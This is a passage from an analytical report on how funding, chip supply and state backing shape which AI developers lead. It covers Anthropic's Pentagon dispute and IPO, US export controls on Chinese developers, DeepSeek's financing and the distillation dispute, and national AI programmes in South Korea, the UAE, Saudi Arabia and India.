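One of Anthropic's backers changed its mind about the company in 2026. The US Defense Department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but then demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Amodei refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

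Anthropic sued the government in March. A judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favour, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a separate, narrower case, and both sides are appealing. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Defense Department within days of Anthropic's break with the department.

Anthropic grew faster than ever in the following months. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), to $47 billion in May and $81 billion at the end of October. It raised $65 billion in May, and its stock market listing in November, the largest in history, raised $107 billion, including its founders' sales. It also took first place on the index, ahead of the company that had replaced it at the Pentagon.

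The dispute is a weak test of how much state support matters, because the state had supplied little. The contract's maximum value was less than 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. The greater threat was that the government could force Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all defence contractors, to choose between their defence work and Anthropic. Anthropic could then have lost most of its compute, its two largest backers and the channel for nearly half its sales. The three companies kept working with Anthropic, so nobody knows how it would have fared without them.

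### Whether the money or the lead came first

Two readings fit the broad facts. In one, Microsoft, Amazon and Google made OpenAI and Anthropic leaders. In the other, the two companies were going to lead anyway and attracted money because investors could see it. The dates favour the second reading at first sight:

| Result | Money that followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft, July 2019 |
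| GPT-3, mid-2020 | A further investment by Microsoft, 2021 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | About $10 billion from Microsoft, January 2023 |
| First public Claude model, March 2023 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon, September 2023 |
| Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, May 2026 | $65 billion the same month |
| Anthropic first on the index, September 2026 | $105 billion in November 2026 |

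Some contracts tie funding to a developer's performance. Amazon pays Anthropic part of a promised $15 billion each time Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. A developer that misses its targets gets less money, so the link between funding and success will partly reflect the terms of the contracts.

But each result in the table also depended on earlier money. OpenAI built GPT-2 with donations but needed Microsoft's machines for GPT-3, which made ChatGPT possible. Anthropic's founders had the skills to build Claude because they had worked on GPT-3, so Microsoft's investment in OpenAI indirectly helped create OpenAI's strongest competitor.

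In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $5 billion and operating losses of $11 billion, so it spent about $16 billion, and revenue covered only 31% of that. As a rough estimate, if it had had only 31% of the compute without outside money, its models would have come out about four to six months later, assuming, as earlier, that effective compute grows between ten- and 50-fold a year. The true delay would probably have been longer, because weaker models would have brought in less revenue to spend on the next ones.

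A four-month delay is enough to change who leads. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held the record for 47 days in spring 2026 before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it. Outside money seems to have been necessary for independent developers to reach the frontier, and its timing could decide who led in a given month. Google reached the frontier without outside money, so a company that is already rich doesn't need it.

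Backing explains much less about which of the two leaders is ahead today. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had received the larger sum when Anthropic overtook it. Sørensen found that experienced venture capitalists owe more of their success to choosing companies than to helping them, which suggests looking for the difference inside the two firms. One possible explanation is Anthropic's early decision to focus on coding, which brought in business customers who pay for what they use and left less of its compute serving free users.

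## Chinese AI developers under American chip controls

OpenAI and Anthropic can bargain with several competing chip suppliers. Chinese developers all preferred one foreign supplier, Nvidia, and since October 2022 the American government has tried to keep Nvidia's best chips from them. The policy is a rough test of how much an outside supplier matters, because Chinese developers should have fallen further behind as the rules tightened if foreign chips were essential. Their best models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, but the gap was widest in 2024.

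But Chinese developers never fully lost access to American chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. The narrow gap therefore can't show that Chinese companies do well without American chips. Their responses as each source closed are more useful evidence.

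### What the rules closed and left open

The first rules required a licence to sell China the best AI chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and the US government then lowered the limits.

| Date | American rule | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia's H800, with slower links between chips |
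| October 2023 | Lower limits, which covered the H800 | Nvidia's H20, slower at arithmetic but with fast memory |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling high-bandwidth memory | Stockpiles, smuggled memory, slower substitutes |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, which Washington agreed to grant from July | Gaming cards, rented chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | H200s, if Beijing allowed them |
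| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chips already in China, small rentals, Chinese chips |

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it never took effect. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

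The sudden changes disrupted even legal trade. IFP's *The H20 Problem* counted more than 1.3 million H20 chips, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to China in 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted that Nvidia sold none there in the quarter that ended that July.

Beijing has also kept American chips out. Washington allowed H200 sales on the condition that exporters show the sales would not hurt American customers and that buyers let an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. But Beijing told its AI companies not to buy them yet, to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A government that backs both chipmakers and AI developers can help one at the expense of the other.

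Chinese companies found other ways to get chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards to use for AI. One smuggling network, which moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement reduced some of this trade. After Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

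Renting was Chinese companies' largest source of restricted chips. They could legally use chips in foreign data centres even when they could not legally buy them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

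The November 2026 rule targets remote access to US AI chips abroad. It requires a licence for chips used in any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together and also covers chips already installed abroad if their owners later rent them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

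Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China as a whole would lose less, since IFP estimates that Chinese companies rent abroad only 1 million of the country's 4.6 million H100 equivalents of computing power in 2026. IFP projects that they will rent 2.8 million of 8.8 million at the end of 2027.

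Losing all the rented chips in 2027 would therefore cut the total by about a third. If effective compute grows 10- to 50-fold a year, that would delay progress by only one to two months. But the loss would fall on the companies that train abroad. A company that lost three quarters of its compute would fall behind by four to seven months, which makes Moonshot's forecast plausible.

All these totals are uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Later purchases explain some, but probably not all, of the difference from IFP's 4.6 million.

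### How much Huawei can replace

The telecommunications company Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are, on average, about seven times as powerful. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4% as much computing power.

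Huawei is most limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China can't yet make much of it. Epoch's estimate shows how much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign suppliers. In the last column below, an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 and an Ascend 910C as 76% of one, a figure from Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

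| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about two fifths of Huawei's output. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year, so in 2027 it will have to replace much of that output before total output can grow.

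Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is also weaker at arithmetic than the 910C, which it replaces. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, while the 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller to get more working chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 26% of SMIC's chips of this generation work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

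The effect is visible at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts. Its computing capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger has electricity to spare but uses it less efficiently. According to Xataka, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power.

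Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in spring 2026 that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. Huawei does this to some extent, linking 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes too few AI chips for this, and that its companies would have to pool them more than any American laboratory does. Huawei's software is also far less mature than Nvidia's, so its hardware probably performs worse than the specifications suggest.

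### DeepSeek before its investors

DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the controls. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for all of it until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). High-Flyer is a borderline case of an outside backer, like the parent company of an American laboratory, but Liang started both businesses and decided how both spent their money.

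In July 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement is credible because he had taken no venture capital.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many readers compared this figure with American companies' total spending on AI.

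DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek's technical report, earlier research and experiments. It also counts the chips at an assumed rent, although DeepSeek owned them and had to pay for them before training could begin. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Those servers could train many models, so $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3, but it is a better guide to what a competitor would need to spend.

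R1 followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek turned V3 into this reasoning model by giving it many problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct answers. DeepSeek later put the cost of this step at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

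DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on Nvidia H800 chips designed to stay within the 2022 limits, which weakens commentators' claim that R1 proved the controls had failed. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage this traffic and designed V3 so that it used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each word. These measures worked around a mild handicap, but V3 does not show how DeepSeek would have managed without Nvidia. Although V3 is also modest in size by current standards, a foreign data centre that rented out a cluster as large as the one used to train it would now exceed the limit on sales to Chinese companies nearly three times over.

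In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reducing its dependence on Nvidia for serving customers. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of them have to work together for weeks with few failures. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

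### Why a rich founder raised money anyway

DeepSeek closed its first outside round in June 2026 at a little over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which its founder, Liang, provided 20 billion. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, put the company's value at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). The internet company Tencent was considering investing about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. A state fund was the only outside investor to receive votes, so Liang kept control.

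A second round followed within months. In November, company records showed that the new investors held 17.3% of DeepSeek, which was valued at about 615 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. That stake is worth about 106 billion yuan, consistent with reports of a 105.5 billion yuan round. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money. State-owned China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7%. The other investors included China Telecom, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker Vivo.

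Together the two rounds brought in about $23 billion, an eighth of what OpenAI has raised. A shortage of chips can become a shortage of money when the available chips are more expensive, so this fundraising doesn't necessarily show that Liang was wrong that money wasn't the constraint. Using Epoch's figures and an assumed price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei therefore needs more capital for the same computing power, although the two chips can move about the same amount of data per dollar.

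More capital can't immediately increase Huawei's output, either. At the Horinger data centre's cost per H100-equivalent, $23 billion would pay for about 290,000 of them, a third of what Huawei will make in 2026. DeepSeek can't buy that many without taking chips from Huawei's other customers. More money would mainly help it outbid other Chinese developers, hire staff or rent chips abroad while that remains legal.

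### Corporate and state backers

Moonshot relied on corporate backers from early on. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, and Alibaba bought a stake of about 36% for roughly $800 million. Tencent also invested. Moonshot's relationship with Alibaba resembles Anthropic's with Google, except that Alibaba, like Moonshot, can't freely buy the best chips.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, raised money from venture capitalists and the investment funds of several city governments. Its shares now trade in Hong Kong.

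| Developer | Main source of money before 2026 | Value in June 2026 | Place on Artificial Analysis's index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent and other investors | $30 billion | 5 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Venture capital and city funds | $95 billion | 6 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | $59 billion | Below 7 |

Moonshot, the lowest-valued of the three companies, had the best model, though it was helped by the timing of Kimi K3's release in July. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Still, all three were financed very differently and came within months of the American leaders, and DeepSeek, which had no outside money, was ahead of the other two in early 2025. They drew on the same pool of engineers, could read each other's published work and faced the same chip shortage. These shared conditions probably explain more of their progress than their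 financing does.

The Chinese state has put much of its money into chips. The "Big Fund", a national investment fund for the industry, held minority stakes in at least 74 chip companies by February 2023, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). Government guidance funds invest about $16 billion a year in companies that probably work on AI, broadly defined. Heffernan, citing Reuters, reports that regulators have also told new data centres that receive state funds to use only Chinese AI chips. This guarantees demand for Huawei's chips but gives the data centres' customers slower machines.

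Even with state support, Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Goldman Sachs expected five large American technology companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and four Chinese ones $102 billion (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a US House committee in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese developers' access to compute. The two causes are hard to separate, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. But controls can't explain all of the 16-fold American advantage in training compute that IFP reports, since American companies also spend 7.5 times as much.

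### Why the gap is narrower than the chips suggest

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American developers about 13 months ahead, but it measures a lead of only 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, or copying stronger models. Distillation on this scale would help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips.

The 13-month figure depends on how fast the frontier moves. A 16-fold difference equals 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, but only 8.5 months at the 50-fold growth that Epoch's central estimates imply. Distillation and all other Chinese advantages would then have to explain only two months, equivalent to having about twice as many chips. IFP's estimate is reasonable, but the share it gives to distillation could easily be much too large.

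Chinese developers prefer to credit their progress to efficient research. DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that they can do a lot with limited hardware. But the cost of training a model at a given level falls quickly everywhere. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost fitted the normal trend. He leads a competitor and supports the controls, but the age of the models he compared is easy to check. Efficient methods also give a challenger a lasting advantage only if the leaders don't adopt them, and DeepSeek published its methods.

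China's supply of skilled people is a less disputed part of the explanation. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay to work there than before. Tsinghua faculty and graduates founded four of the best-known start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu. But Recorded Future judged in 2025 that China had too few AI specialists and that the United States still had the advantage in attracting them. The other explanations probably depend on a large supply of engineers, since a company without them could not use published methods or get much from rented chips.

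Published methods help other developers too. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked but kept its method secret, and DeepSeek published its own version four months later. Chinese developers also build on each other's work. Moonshot's 2025 model K2 used a design close to that of DeepSeek's V3. Openness can keep the whole group near the frontier even if each company has little compute, which is one reason that counting a single developer's chips understates its resources.

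Chinese developers stockpiled and rented chips, so their shortage was smaller than the export rules suggest. The 16-fold figure already allows for many of those chips, so they can't also explain why Chinese models do better than that figure predicts. Any hidden chips could explain it, because they would make the true ratio smaller. American officials have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called that accusation, and a separate accusation of distillation, entirely unfounded.

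### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation is often legitimate, as when companies use it to make small versions of their own models. CNAS (2026) distinguishes this from "adversarial" distillation, in which someone extracts a model's abilities on a large scale without the owner's consent.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, or training on their outputs. DeepSeek replied in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 that September. It said it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that V3's training data came partly from the web and therefore contained text written by other companies' models. Anthropic has since alleged that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. In September 2026 the American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale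 distillation.

Chinese officials told the Commerce Department in July that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete promises, according to an American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. It found researchers using American models to solve problems and write code for training data, and companies selling software that automates this work. Many of these projects aimed to build small, cheap models for industry, so they are evidence that the practice is common but only weak evidence of how the leading developers trained their best models.

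The messages contain little text compared with a training set. If each of the 151 million answers contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Alibaba would have collected 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distilled answers therefore can't replace the main stage of training, which uses the most compute. They are more useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches its model to reason, write code and carry out long tasks, and a small number of good examples can help a lot.

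Reuters likewise concluded that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. As with East Germany's stolen information, a developer probably has to be near the frontier already to gain much from distillation.

### The case that controls work slowly

Supporters of the controls argue that the effects take years to appear because chips last for years. High-Flyer's A100s, the H800s sold before October 2023 and the memory that Huawei stockpiled reduced the early impact. The stockpiles are now running out, while the leaders' chips improve quickly. Epoch AI expects that by next year Huawei's best chip will have, on paper, about a seventeenth of the performance of Nvidia's best. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

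Complaints from Chinese companies suggest that the chip shortage is real. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to chips, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, noted in arguing for strict controls. The executives have no obvious reason to invent a shortage when talking to investors, although they may hope that complaining will persuade Washington to relax the rules.

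The computing power that renewed chip sales would add is a good measure of what the controls take away. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would raise China's current total by about 65%, by IFP's count. That is worth roughly one and a half to two and a half months of progress, which would not close a lead of six months or more. Training clusters would grow by more than 65% if they received most of the new chips.

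The companies that ask for tighter rules stand to benefit from them. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens controls and stops distillation, and in the other, it doesn't and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys huge numbers of chips that would otherwise be available to others. Its interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Epoch's production estimates support a good part of it.

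### The case that controls spur self-reliance

Opponents of the controls argue that cutting Chinese developers off from a supplier creates customers for its replacement. Nvidia's sales in China once paid for its research, and the controls gave that market to Huawei. Huawei expects to nearly double its chip output in 2026, from about 800,000 units, and has moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, had 9.5% of world revenue from ordinary memory in the second quarter of 2026 and has begun making high-bandwidth memory on a small scale, according to Heffernan. In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

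Recorded Future concluded that the controls had almost certainly led Beijing to speed up its funding of chips and computing infrastructure. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Beijing already wanted its own chip industry when it could still buy freely. It set up the Big Fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls had a more distinctive effect on private companies. Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to adopt Huawei's immature software while Nvidia's chips were easy to get, but now they have a reason to. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train some.

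China finished its uranium enrichment plant without Soviet experts, which supports the self-reliance argument, but Huawei has to catch up with a competitor that keeps improving. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to matter more from 2028, and it doesn't expect Huawei to catch up before 2030. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American commentators often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities.

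The two cases conflict less than their advocates suggest, because the controls can slow Chinese AI developers for the rest of this decade and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. The delay matters more if the AI race ends soon, but the stronger chip industry might matter more over decades, particularly if domestic chips eventually free Chinese developers from relying on any foreign supplier.

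The coming year will test how much Chinese developers depend on foreign suppliers better than the past four did. Foreign data centres must have their licences by mid-February, Huawei's stock of foreign memory should be exhausted, and American companies are trying harder to block distillation. If Chinese developers still release models at the same pace in late 2027 and stay about as close to the frontier, foreign chips were less essential than the developers' own executives believed. A lag of nine months, the figure in one recent projection, would mean that foreign supply mattered but had shortened the lag by only two or three months. A lag of more than a year would suggest that American companies had supplied much of the capability that made China look like a close rival.

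## Governments that build AI with foreign chips and capital

The American government tries to keep the best chips from Chinese developers, but it approves sales to many other countries, and American companies help to build their data centres. If foreign backing could bring a country to the frontier, it should do so in these countries, but so far no state outside the United States and China has reached it. South Korea's AI effort is the closest, at roughly nine months behind, and its main backer is the South Korean government.

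| Country | Sponsor | Announced | In place by late 2026 | Best-known model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Abu Dhabi, through the company G42 and the fund MGX | A five-gigawatt campus | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon | Unclear |
| Saudi Arabia | The state, through the company HUMAIN | More than $100 billion | First cloud services running, $667 million of new loans signed | Arabic-language models | Unclear |
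| South Korea | The science ministry | $3.5 billion from 2027 | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for competing teams | Motif 3 | About 9 months |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission | A little over $1 billion | More than 45,000 chips at subsidised prices | Sarvam 105B | Unclear |

### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It picked five teams and lent them Nvidia chips. By August 2026 it had cut the field to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

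The strongest Korean model came from the start-up Motif Technologies, whose team the ministry had just eliminated from the contest. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. It trailed the top model by 16 points, while the best Korean model at the contest's first evaluation had trailed by 19, according to *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* (OhmyNews).

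The 16-point gap can be converted into months if the frontier has moved at a steady pace. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models of May 2024, scores about 18 on this index, and the best public model of June 2026 scored 61. At that rate of 1.7 points a month, Motif 3 is about nine months behind. The same conversion would put Moonshot's Kimi K3 less than two months behind in early September, but Epoch AI's index put it more than four months behind on the day of its release, so nine months probably understates Korea's lag. All four Korean teams scored at least 31, so the three that survived could be from nine to 19 months behind.

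Motif was eliminated because benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35 points and ordinary users 25, and the ministry gave credit for use in industry and public services. Motif must now continue without the state's chips. If it keeps pace with the three teams that still have them, the chips made little difference, though this test is imperfect because the ministry didn't choose the loser at random.

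Korean officials have begun to doubt their national AI model contest. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in August that the contest's evaluation system lagged behind global standards, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry still plans to name two finalists in February 2027, but it has conceded that the pace of progress abroad has made the original goal harder to reach, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

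A second, much larger programme will start in March 2027. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the government wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) as equity, which companies must match with private money. Of the government's money, 800 billion won would buy training data and 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. That is about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings and power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips, though of an older generation.

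None of the 4.7 trillion won has been spent. President Lee Jae Myung asked parliament for it on November 2, and his party's majority will probably approve it, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. The National Growth Fund, which combines state and private finance, had already provided over 8 trillion won to "AI-related firms" by November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*. That category includes far more than model developers.

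### The Gulf states: large plans and American chips

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, leads the project with American partners.

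A lack of money doesn't seem to be holding the Emirates back in AI. The country has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs close to $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a survey of what national AI programmes can achieve. Yet the country's own Falcon models, which are open-weight, are not among the world's leaders. In August, only the United States, China and South Korea had entries for the year on Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to OhmyNews. Epoch doesn't choose models by capability alone, so the Emirates' absence from the list is only weak evidence of a large gap in capability.

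Part of the $148 billion went abroad, and the Emirates itself backs American developers. Its fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says that funds in the region are reportedly discussing a further $20–30 billion financing round. Small stakes like these give an investor a share of a frontier developer's profits but no say over who may use its models.

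Saudi Arabia set up HUMAIN in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the state's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51% and the oil company Aramco 49%. Its plans are far ahead of its contracts:

| HUMAIN's computing capacity | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Target for 2034 | More than 6,000 |
| Target for 2030 | 3,000 |
| Target for 2027 | 1,700 |
| Expanded agreement with Nvidia, October 2026 | Up to 84 |
| Of which due in the last quarter of 2026 | 14 |
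| Chips covered by the November 2026 loans | About 25 |

Humain's agreement with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips, and an unnamed American client will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves at most 34 megawatts for everyone else, including anyone in Saudi Arabia who wants to train a model. The $667 million of loans is part of a non-binding $1.2 billion framework, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

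HUMAIN wants to sign tenants first and will use their contracts to raise outside money. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 megawatts at a separate site from late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Some of HUMAIN's services already run on Nvidia and AMD chips, as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports, and the company has agreed to develop AI for the region with the French developer Mistral. On this evidence, HUMAIN mainly hosts other companies' computing, which can be profitable but teaches it little about training frontier models.

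### India's subsidised chips

India's government spreads a small budget over many recipients. The IndiaAI Mission has Rs 10,372 crore, or a little over $1 billion, and the largest part, Rs 4,563 crore, is for computing. By June 2026 private providers had made more than 45,000 chips available through the scheme, and by August 237 projects had used them, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The budget is an allocation, so the number of projects is a better guide to how much of it has reached developers.

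The best-known result is Sarvam 105B, which the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam trained from scratch and released in February 2026. Sarvam got a 40% discount on chips, and the government paid the difference to the cloud providers, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. In return, the government is due to receive 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar calls the model's November update one of the best "Flash-Lite class" models, meaning small, cheap ones. So even by its maker's account, the model competes on price and Indian languages, well below the frontier.

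The Emirati company G42 has agreed to deploy a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras, according to Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*. A second backer makes India less dependent on any one source of money, but the chips still come from the United States.

### What the supplier can withhold

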